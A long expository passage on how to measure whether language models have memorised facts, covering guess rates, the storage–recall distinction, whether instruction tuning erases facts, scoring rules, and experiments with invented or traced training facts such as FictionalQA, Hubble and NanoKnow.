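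More parameters cannot make up for facts missing from the training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Llama models trained on ordinary text scored 34.5% on LAMA with 1 billion parameters and 40.3% with 3 billion. Those trained on anonymised text scored 3.7% and 3.8%.

The kind of text a model is trained on can affect recall as well as storage. Abdin and colleagues argue that if a fact appears only in web forums, a model will assign it a low probability in a chat, and that rewriting the fact in a chatbot's style makes it more accessible. A model trained on a mixture with more rewritten pages could therefore store fewer facts but recall a larger share of them.

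Phi is no longer the only model family trained on synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training collection with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them based on rephrased web text. Rephrasing a page can preserve its facts, whereas a newly written maths exercise may contain none, so the share of synthetic text alone is a poor guide to how many facts a model was trained on.

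### What a tester can hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same questions, wording, solved examples and scoring rule for every model, and allows each model enough tokens to finish its answer. Base models should be compared only with other base models. The facts should be older than the earliest training cut-off, and no single family's results should decide which questions to keep. Guess rates should be estimated separately for each model and relation, because a model that has seen more text may also have learned more about which names are common in which countries.

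A tester cannot equalise the training text of finished models. Developers seldom disclose how often the training text states a given fact, and token totals don't show how much of the text was repeated. Phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, but only about 3.3 trillion were distinct, and it went through its synthetic text almost 14 times. Comparing sizes within a family, as Smith and colleagues did, removes only some of these differences. Gemma 3 12B was trained on three times as many tokens as Gemma 3 4B, and the smaller Ministral models are cut-down versions of the larger ones.

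Testers also can't control recall, which can differ enough between models to change a conclusion. If Gemma 3 4B recalled 90% of its stored facts, Qwen3 4B recalled 75%, and neither ever guessed correctly, their TriviaQA scores of 64% and 53% would both correspond to a memorisation rate of about 71%.

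## Does instruction tuning remove facts or only change the answers?

Developers often release a base model and an instruction-tuned version. The two share almost all of their training text, but their closed-book accuracy can differ by 30 percentage points or more, and which version scores higher varies between studies.

One explanation for the gap is that tuning removes facts. It may erase them from the parameters, which lowers the stored share s in the identity A = sr + (1 − s)g, or leave them stored but inaccessible to ordinary prompts, which lowers the recall rate r. Another is that tuning changes only how the model answers, for instance by making it more cautious or long-winded. The gap could also come from the test, if the prompt or scoring rule suits one version of the model better than the other.

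Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it a format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, calls this "superficial alignment hypothesis" influential and notes that a suitable prompt can make a base model behave much like a tuned one. Tuning has mixed effects on how often a model gives the true answer when the prompt states a false one, but this is a different measure from closed-book accuracy.

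### A base model that beats its tuned version

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, argue that instruction tuning removes facts from a model. They entered a competition in which a language model with at most 32 billion parameters has to complete subject–relation pairs, such as a lake and its area, without retrieval or further training. To choose a model, they tested several on 100 questions about areas. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value, so lucky guesses should be rare.

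The base models completed unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". The tuned models completed the same sentences and also answered the questions in chat format. Each model answered every question 8 to 12 times. Voted accuracy is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer was correct, and the ceiling is the share for which at least one answer was correct.

| Model | Voted accuracy: base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, unfinished sentence | Ceiling: base | Ceiling: tuned |
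|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The chat format cannot explain the gap for Gemma 3 27B, because the tuned version did no better with the base model's prompt. Khalil and Mourad conclude that tuning removed facts from the model. They don't think all tuning has this effect, since Gemma 2 27B is the same size and lost only 8 points.

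The competition had 475 test questions covering six relations. It scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it gives. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 and the instruction-tuned version 0.568. The gap was widest for questions about area (0.820 against 0.617) and very small for those about neighbouring countries (0.958 against 0.946).

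Those two entries differed in procedure as well as parameters. The tuned version proposed answers in chat format and then checked each one with a yes-or-no question, while the base version continued lists of solved examples. When Khalil and Mourad ran the base model's procedure on both versions, the gap for Gemma 3 27B shrank from 0.116 to 0.085. Tuning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the original gap for that model, and the procedure for the rest. With the same procedure for both versions, the gap was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

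### Has the tuned model forgotten?

The scores on the 100 area questions are slightly too high, because Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings and reported the one that scored best on those same questions for each version. They acknowledge this and add that picking the best wording helps a model more if its results vary widely between wordings. This could hardly produce a gap of 29 points. The gaps of 8 points are less certain, since a score of about 0.7 on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

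The fall in the ceiling is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. If the tuned model gives the right area with a probability of 5%, ten attempts will all miss it 60% of the time. At 1%, they will all miss it 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The two ceilings in the results table also come from different prompts, unfinished sentences for the base model and chat format for the tuned model.

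Tuning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which makes less likely answers even harder to find in a small sample. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and grouped similar ones. The base version averaged 9.26 different answers per question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) suggests that tuning does this partly by steering a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which fewer continuations are likely.

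Tuning can make a model more successful on a single attempt while reducing the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their tuned versions on tasks that involve using tools, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. On the shopping tasks, the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B was more successful than the base version on a single attempt, and tuning raised the share of tasks it always solved from 0% to 26%. But tuning also raised the share it never solved in 128 attempts from 12% to 44%.

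However, narrowing alone cannot explain the results for Gemma 3. If tuning only concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, the most frequent answer would stay the same, and so would voted accuracy. Gemma 3 27B's voted accuracy fell by 29 points, so on at least 29 of the 100 questions a wrong answer must have replaced the right one as the most frequent. The right answer may still be in the parameters but ranked below a wrong one, or it may be gone.

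A net fall of 29 could also combine, say, 35 losses with 6 gains. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count losses and gains separately on multiple-choice tests. They found that instruction tuning of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused low to moderate losses overall, with the largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. They caution that a lost answer may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that is still in the model.

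Their correction for lucky guesses may also be too small. If a model has memorised the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and tuning changes nothing, its accuracy is 70% before and after. But if it guesses afresh each time, 7.5% of its answers will change from right to wrong by chance. The correction subtracts only 3%, because it assumes that questions the model guessed before tuning are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards. The remaining 4.5% would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

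### Why ListQA points the other way

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found that tuned models did better. Their test has 9,045 questions that call for lists of three to ten items, such as the college sports teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. A judge model compares each item with the reference list, and the score is again F1. The tuned version scored higher in all three pairs, with 16.0% against 9.1% for Gemma 4 31B, 8.3% against 4.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, and 13.4% against 8.6% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

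The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Area questions | ListQA |
|---|---|---|
| Required answer | One number | A list of 3–10 items, sometimes with details of each |
| Prompt for base models | Unfinished sentence | Solved examples in a minimal chat format |
| Prompt for tuned models | Chat, or the same unfinished sentence | Instructions without examples |
| Answers per question | 8–12, with the most frequent one counting | 1 |
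| Scoring | Within 5% of the reference | A program splits up the list and a judge marks each item |
| Model families | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Mistral Nemo | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 |

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave examples only to the base models, because a base model may not understand an instruction without them. They argue that this isolates the effect of the training stage. It is a sensible way to get usable answers from both versions, but the prompt changes along with the parameters, so either could cause the gap between the versions. Khalil and Mourad controlled for this better by using the same prompt for both.

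Formatting accounts for some of the gap. Gemma 4's base version produced no recognisable list for 13.9% of questions and an inconsistent mixture of formats for another 15.6%, compared with 2.0% and 0.7% for the tuned version. If all those base answers scored zero but would have scored as well as the others with proper formatting, the base model's score would rise from 9.1% to 12.9%, still below the tuned version's 16.0%. Both tuned Qwen models also stay ahead of their base versions under the same calculation.

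Taking one answer per question may also put base models at a disadvantage. Their answers vary more, so a single answer is less likely to be the one they give most often, which a vote over many answers can identify. Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern on tool-using tasks, where base models did worse with one attempt but often better with many.

The need to produce a list is probably not the main reason for the reversal. The competition Khalil and Mourad entered also had questions that required lists of award winners, and although there were only ten of these, their base model scored higher on them than the tuned one, 0.338 to 0.271. The tuning may have changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Running both generations on both tests, with the same prompts for base and tuned versions, would show whether the reversal comes from the models or the tests.

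### Declining to answer

Tuned Gemma 4 listed fewer than three items for 29.0% of the ListQA questions, compared with 3.6% for the base version, even though every reference list has at least three. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning makes models more conservative. A model that leaves out an answer because it is unsure scores lower, but it may still have memorised the fact.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with two of OpenAI's tuned models on SimpleQA:

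| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini has memorised slightly more than GPT-5 Thinking Mini. But GPT-5 Thinking Mini would draw level if it answered the questions it had declined and got one in 26 of them right. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since a guess may be right and "I don't know" never earns a mark. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, among the company's earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini also declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

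A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions shows why correct, wrong and declined answers need to be reported separately. A base model has stored 400 of the facts, recalls them all and guesses a tenth of the other 600 correctly, so it gets 460 right. One tuned version keeps all 400 facts but declines to answer 45 of those questions, along with 450 of the ones it would have to guess. Another tuned version always answers but has lost 100 of the facts. If both still guess correctly a tenth of the time, each gets 370 right, so accuracy alone can't show which one lost facts. The first declines 495 questions and gets 135 wrong, while the second gets 630 wrong.

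| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 460 | 540 | 0 | 46% | 46% |
| Tuned, cautious | 370 | 135 | 495 | 37% | 73% |
| Tuned, forgetful | 370 | 630 | 0 | 37% | 37% |

The cautious and forgetful versions have the same accuracy, but only the forgetful one stores fewer facts than the base model. A tester could tell them apart by telling both to give their best guess every time. The cautious version would then recall the 45 facts it had withheld and guess another 45 correctly, returning to 460 correct answers.

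High accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer does not show that it has stored more facts, because a model could score 100% by answering only the one question it was surest of.

Declining to answer is unlikely to explain most of Gemma 3's loss of accuracy on areas. A tuned model is unlikely to decline when it is continuing a sentence, and Gemma 3 27B scored about the same that way as in chat format. The overall competition scores are harder to interpret, because nearly 20% of the questions had no answer and a model got full marks for leaving those blank. Part of a higher score may come from correctly leaving questions blank.

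### Long answers

Tuned models often reply in full sentences, which exact match rejects. To see how much this matters, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark models' answers to 301 questions. One of the models was davinci-003, a tuned version of GPT-3 that *When Not to Trust Language Models* had also tested.

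| Prompt for davinci-003 | Exact match | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| Question after 64 solved examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |

The examples raised accuracy by 21 points when measured by exact match, but by only 4 when measured by the human judges. Most of the apparent gain came from teaching the model to answer briefly, so exact match alone would have greatly overstated the improvement in recall.

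Automatic judges make the opposite mistake with long answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues used davinci-003 to grade its own zero-shot answers, the measured accuracy was 77.1%, higher than under human grading. Davinci-003 accepted 30 answers that contained unsupported claims and that the human judges had rejected. GPT-4 accepted only nine of these, so the size of the error depends on the judge.

The scoring rule can even determine whether the base model or the tuned model scores higher. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaMA 7B with Vicuna 7B, a tuned counterpart. Without examples in the prompt, Vicuna scored higher on exact match (24.65% to 14.65%), but LLaMA scored higher on substring match (35.20% to 33.25%). Here the base model, rather than the tuned one, tended to give long answers. With ten solved examples,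 LLaMA scored 2 to 4 points higher under both rules.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that tuning harms recall, and most of their pairs of base and tuned models support this when the prompt contains examples. Without examples, Falcon 40B is a clear exception. Its tuned version scored 40.25% on substring match and its base version 30.90%, though the base version scored 2 points higher with ten examples in the prompt. Substring match can also overstate recall for a model that keeps writing, because a longer answer has more chances to contain the right name.

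### Telling erased facts from hidden ones

Better prompts and scoring can remove some causes of a gap, but they cannot show what happened to the facts behind the remaining wrong answers. One approach is to compare the internal states of the two versions, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris. If the model then became more likely to judge the false statement true, they took the replaced state to carry part of the fact.

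The internal states that mattered were in almost the same places before and after tuning, with correlations of at least 0.98 for the final tuned version of Llama. States copied from the base model also nearly always worked in the tuned one. This supports the view that tuning leaves facts in place, but the statements tested were simple ones about topics such as cities and translations. A model could keep those facts and still lose rarer ones, such as the areas of obscure lakes. Judging whether a statement is true is also easier than producing the answer, as the research on hidden knowledge in internal states found.

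Laubrock shows that tuning can change how a model uses information without removing it. Simple classifiers could tell from the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' own answers were poor, and tuning made them worse on average. But tuning improved several models' judgements of whether statements containing "not" were true. Both tasks gave the model the text to judge in the prompt, so the results don't show how tuning affects stored facts.

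Brief retraining is a more direct test of whether the facts are gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

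They then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken at the model's low point, and to 96% for the copy taken at the end of its training on the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the tested facts, so the model must still have had them stored. Ordinary closed-book accuracy was no higher than about 20% at the end, which would have suggested that most of the facts were gone.

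Hidden and eroded facts can also occur together. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained the language model OLMo 2 1B only on new facts, and its recall of facts it had already learned collapsed. They then took the update to each weight matrix and subtracted the single direction that accounted for the most change. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. A slower loss remained, which they attribute to changes that damage facts individually.

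Both experiments trained models on new facts, whereas instruction tuning mainly teaches a way of responding, so neither result shows what happened to Gemma 3. Both versions of Gemma 3 can be downloaded, so a researcher could run the same tests on them. The retraining test would need a few hundred more questions about areas. The researcher would briefly train both versions on half of these, in the same format, and test them on the rest.

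If the tuned version caught up with the base model after brief retraining, tuning had only hidden the areas. If it stayed 29 points behind, it would be more likely that tuning had erased them, though such retraining may not bring back every hidden fact. It would then be worth trying to subtract the main direction of change between the two versions, because any areas that reappeared could not have come from new training.

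## Tests in which it is known what the model was trained on

Outsiders don't know what the developer of a model such as GPT-5 trained it on, so they can't tell from ordinary questions whether the model has memorised an answer or guessed it. If it correctly says that a minor novelist was born in Leeds, its training text may have stated this a thousand times, once or never. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to memorise the fact, because the fact may not have been in its training text.

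To know whether a model was trained on a fact, researchers can teach it facts they have made up, or they can take a model with open training text and search that text for each answer. Having the training text isn't always enough, however. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, point out that it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because the text repeated it or because the sentence was simple.

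### Invented events

*FictionalQA* used GPT-4o to invent 100 events. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a sheet of details such as names, places and dates, and then 15 documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, corporate manuals, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. It also wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036 questions.

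They then trained base models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. In one version, the documents covered two-thirds of the events, and the researchers held back everything about the rest. The models never trained on the questions. Unlike the invented names that Saynova and colleagues used, the held-back events have correct answers, so accuracy on them directly measures the guess rate.

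The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose between four answers:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Held-back events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The first row alone is not good evidence that the model memorised facts, because the model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. If the accuracy before training is used as the guess rate, the correction for guessing gives a memorisation rate of (0.453 − 0.319)/(1 − 0.319), or 20%. Using the final accuracy on the held-back events instead gives 3%. Even the 3% is doubtful, because the final gap of 1.9 points is about the size of its standard error, and most of it was there before training.

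Some of the wrong options were poor, which helps explain how the model improved on events it hadn't read about. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards, although this was one of the held-back events. It had probably become better at picking a person's name for "who" questions. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions. The researchers have since released a set with better options, but they didn't use it in these experiments.

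The models may still have memorised some facts. In another version, the researchers trained the models on documents about all 100 events and held back five documents per event. Both versions used about 1,000 training documents, but the models improved more on the questions when those documents covered every event.

### Facts with and without exact wording

*FictionalQA* also tested verbatim memorisation by asking models to reproduce the last 50 tokens of each document. During roughly the first 500 training steps, the models became better at predicting held-back documents as well as the training documents. Their answers to the questions improved too, well before the strongest models could reproduce all the endings. With more repetition, the models reproduced the training documents exactly, while their predictions of held-back documents got worse. When fictional text made up half or all of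 the training mixture, the models showed only verbatim memorisation, with no early period of wider improvement.

Models trained on the sheets of details soon predicted them almost perfectly, so an extraction test would have ranked the sheets as the best-memorised text. Yet these models improved least on the questions, even though a sheet lists the facts more plainly than a news article does. The reason is unclear. There were only 66 sheets, so training repeated them far more often than the documents, and the smaller improvement could have come from this repetition or from the lack of varied wording.

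### Facts learned by rote

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall by teaching models facts in a form that no ordinary question resembles. They took five relations, such as author, capital and mother, and invented 100 subjects for each, which they paired at random with existing names. One training line for "mother" consisted of "Gene Finley", then a new, meaningless token that stood for the relation, then "Cody Ross".

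After 20 passes through these lines, Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave the right answer every time when the prompt contained the token, so it had stored all the facts. When the researchers asked ordinary questions in ten different wordings, it was right only 38% of the time. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on ordinary questions about half of the facts, all in the same wording. On the other half, accuracy across the ten wordings rose to 75%.

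In the identity A = sr + (1 − s)g, the stored share s was 1 throughout, and the recall rate r rose from 0.38 to 0.75. The tuning questions left out the tested facts, so tuning can't have taught them to the model. Guessing can't explain the rise either, because the names were paired at random, so a name like Gene Finley gives no clue to the mother's name.

Tuning on questions about a single book, all in the same wording, raised accuracy on book authors to about 75%. How well the model had first learned the facts mattered more than the amount of tuning. After three passes of rote learning, the model named 48% of the authors when prompted with the token, and tuning on 50 of the facts brought it to only 35% on ordinary questions. After ten passes, the same tuning brought it to 98%. Tuning improved all eight models in the study, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

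The 75% somewhat overstates what the model had learned about each relation. When a prompt consisted of a subject's name followed by small talk, such as a remark about the weather, the model still produced the "right" answer 26% of the time, up from 3% before tuning. It may therefore have answered some real questions by producing whatever name it had stored with the subject, in which case it would also name Gene Finley's mother if asked for his teacher.

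Recall also depended on the subject's name, as it did in RedirectQA. The tuned model could answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese when Wu and colleagues kept the names in English, but not when they translated the names too.

### Do invented facts behave like real ones?

Both studies trained their models on the invented facts only after the main training, and exposed them to those facts very often. A real but obscure fact might appear a few times among trillions of tokens. *FictionalQA* leaves open whether its documents would have any observable effect if they made up 0.0005% of the training text instead of 5%.

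Invented facts are also isolated from the rest of what a model is trained on. A model trained on text about a real director's other films can connect a new film to them, but nothing else in its training text is about Gene Finley. This makes guessing easier to rule out, but it may also make invented facts harder to recall than real ones, so a recall rate measured on them might not apply to real facts.

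*Hubble* is closer to ordinary training. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with added passages, including real questions and answers from PopQA and biographies of invented people. They randomly chose whether each passage would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Easy and hard facts were therefore equally likely to be repeated, so difficulty cannot explain why models did better on facts with more copies. The added passages made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

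In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding one copy of a PopQA question to the training data was enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy also rose slightly on PopQA questions that had not been added, so part of the gain came from something other than memorising answers, perhaps practice with the format. *FictionalQA* has the same problem to a much greater degree.

The same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens. When the added passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. So even a complete record of the training text does not show which facts a model still holds.

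Recall of the invented biographies depended heavily on the prompt. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included the preceding or surrounding details, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. When there were many copies, a model trained on paraphrases did better with the name alone than one trained on exact repeats.

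For real questions, the comparison measures only the effect of the added copies. Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched the added passages, but a page that stated the same fact in other words could have remained. A model could have memorised the answer from such a page, and the comparison would not detect this, just as counterfactual memorisation does not for a fact with many sources. The invented biographies avoid this problem.

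### Looking up the answers

Gu and colleagues built NanoKnow for nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. For each of 14,180 questions from two tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD, they retrieved the 100 documents that best matched it. They called a question supported if at least one of these documents contained the answer and a language model judged that the surrounding passage answered the question.

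The last step is needed because an answer can appear in a document that doesn't state the fact. One question was who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about, and the reference answer is Rihanna. The search found her name in a passage about the musicians that Icelandic artists have worked with. For Natural Questions, 73.9% of questions had the answer somewhere in a retrieved document, but only 66.2% had a passage that answered the question, so about one in ten apparent matches was a coincidence.

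Searching for names can produce much larger errors. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and other entities throughout English Wikipedia. Their labels distinguish the Buffalo Bills football team from the city of Buffalo, and cover mentions that don't use the name, such as "the team". When they searched for passages about an entity, more than 97% of the results were correct using the labels, but as low as 27% using the name itself.

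The next table gives accuracy on the supported part of Natural Questions, as marked by a language model. The ranges cover different versions of nanochat at each size.

| Parameters | Closed-book | With a passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.5–1.4% | 1.6–2.3% |
| 1.9 billion | 22.4–22.6% | 47.6–49.2% |
| 2.2 billion | 27.1–28.3% | 52.2–52.8% |

Gu and colleagues report that the score rises by 26.9 points, or "19.2%", from the best small version to the best large one. The number of points is right, but the percentage should be about 1,900%, since the score rises from 1.4% to 28.3%. The "19.7%" they report for SQuAD has the same mistake.

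In the two larger sizes, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. The smallest models showed no such pattern, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that these models lack the capacity to memorise. But the smallest models got only about 2% right even when given the answer. They could barely answer questions, so their closed-book scores are almost no evidence of what they had stored.

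Accuracy on the unsupported questions gives a rough estimate of the guess rate. Under exact match, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models answered 0.8% of them correctly, compared with 19.6% of the supported ones. Correcting for guesses lowers the 19.6% only to 19.0%. The estimate is rough because the two groups of questions are not matched. Some unsupported questions are nearly impossible, such as one about who won "last year's" college basketball championship, and these make the estimate too low. Others may have an answer in a document that the search missed, which would make it too high.

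The same mismatch affects the results when a passage is supplied. On SQuAD, that model answered 67.2% of supported questions and 55.4% of unsupported ones correctly under exact match, although it had the original passage each time. Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge helps a model use a passage. The supported questions may also just be easier, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 5 when a language model marks the answers.

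NanoKnow's main weakness is that it can't explain the model's wrong answers. The model missed about 80% of the supported questions, even though its training text contained the answers. It may have failed either to store them or to recall them.

### Counting phrases

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, look at how often the training text connects a question with its answer. They pair phrases from questions with phrases of similar meaning from the answers, and calculate

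P(a | q) = C(q, a)/C(q)

C(q, a) is the number of times the question phrase q and the answer phrase a appear in the same document, and C(q) is the number of times q appears in total. If "first man on the Moon" appears 1,000 times, 600 of them in a document that also contains "Neil Armstrong", then C(q, a)/C(q) is 0.6.

They rank all the pairs by this number, and again by the probability the model assigns to the answer phrase. Their measure of "distributional memorisation" is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

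For Pythia models, the correlation was highest on TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. The paper reports this figure for three-word phrases in one place and for five-word phrases in another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the correlation fell as models grew, and for translation and mathematics it was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation more for factual questions than for the other tasks.

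This is a reasonable way to compare tasks, but the correlation doesn't measure the share of facts a model has memorised. If a model had memorised every fact, it would give all the right answers a probability close to 1, however often they appeared, and the correlation could vanish. The correlation could also be high for a model that had learned only loose associations, because the count includes documents that mention both phrases without stating the fact.

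Wang and colleagues also show that recall can vary with the instructions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the TriviaQA instructions in wording that was either common or rare in the training text. Pythia 12B scored 28.7% with the common wording and 23.2% with the rare wording, and the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B scored 29% and 10%. Each model's parameters, and therefore its stored facts, were the same in both conditions.

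### A matched test with made-up numbers

Suppose a researcher invents 2,000 novelists, gives each a home country, and chooses 1,000 of them at random to appear in training articles. The other 1,000 have similar names but do not appear in the training data. The researcher asks the model which country each novelist comes from before and after training it on the articles, then asks again after briefly tuning it on the same kind of question about real novelists.

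| | Novelists in the articles | Novelists left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 12% |
| After training | 58% | 20% |
| After brief tuning | 68% | 20% |

Accuracy on the novelists left out rises from 12% to 20% because the model learns from the articles which names go with which countries, so the guess rate after training is 20%. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) found a real effect of this kind in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* When they added number exercises to a model's training, it improved by 9.0% and 25.7% on two sets of reading questions whose answers it was very unlikely to have memorised. A guess rate measured before training would not include such improvements.

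After training, the difference between the two groups is 38 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. The formula s = (A − g)/(r − g) gives s = 0.38/(r − 0.20). If the model recalls everything it has stored, r = 1 and s = 0.38/0.80 = 47.5%. If it recalls less, s is larger, so 47.5% is a minimum. Brief tuning widens the difference to 48 points and raises the minimum to 0.48/0.80 = 60%. Since the tuning questions did not mention the invented novelists, the model must already have stored the facts it now recalls.

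If the true memorisation rate is 60%, the model had stored 600 of the 1,000 facts after training. It recalled 500 of them and guessed 80 of the other 400 correctly, for an accuracy of 58%. This was close to the memorisation rate only because the 80 correct guesses nearly made up for the 100 failed recalls.

The calculation assumes that the 400 facts the model failed to store were as easy to guess as the facts about the novelists left out of the training data. This could be wrong if the model was more likely to store a country that suited the novelist's name. The researcher could check by scoring typical and untypical names separately.

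### Choosing a test

The tests differ in cost and in what they can separate:

| Test | What it requires | What it separates | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events, some held back (*FictionalQA*) | Further training of an existing model | Learned facts from guesses | Poor answer options or a shared style can hide the difference |
| Rote learning, then tuning (Wu and colleagues) | Further training in two stages | Storage from recall | Real training text rarely presents facts in this form |
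| Random additions to the training text (*Hubble*) | Training from scratch, or the published models | The effect of repetition from a fact's difficulty | Other pages may state the real facts |
| Looking up answers (NanoKnow) | A model with open training text | Questions the text answers from those it doesn't | The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty |
| Phrase counts (Wang and colleagues) | Open training text and the model's probabilities | Tasks on which probabilities follow the text's frequencies from others | It counts associations as well as facts |

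The best tests for the dispute over guessing leave out facts chosen at random, because the guess rate is then measured on facts of the same kind as those the model was trained on. NanoKnow can give a rough estimate for real questions. Phrase counts can't help much, since a model that guesses by association may produce the same correlation as one that has learned the facts.

Rote learning is the clearest test of recall, because prompting with the token shows what the model has stored before anyone asks an ordinary question. It proves that a model can hold a fact and still fail most questions about it. NanoKnow could help to settle how often this happens with real facts if a researcher briefly tuned nanochat on some of the supported questions and tested it on the rest. A large improvement on those would suggest that the model had stored facts it failed to recall.

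None of these studies tests whether ordinary instruction tuning removes facts. The *Hubble* models would suit this experiment because they are public and the number of times each invented biography was added to the training data is known. A researcher could instruction-tune the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the biographies and, if accuracy fell, try the brief retraining that Zheng and colleagues used to bring back hidden facts. Accuracy on the biographies that were never added would show how much of any recovery was guessing.
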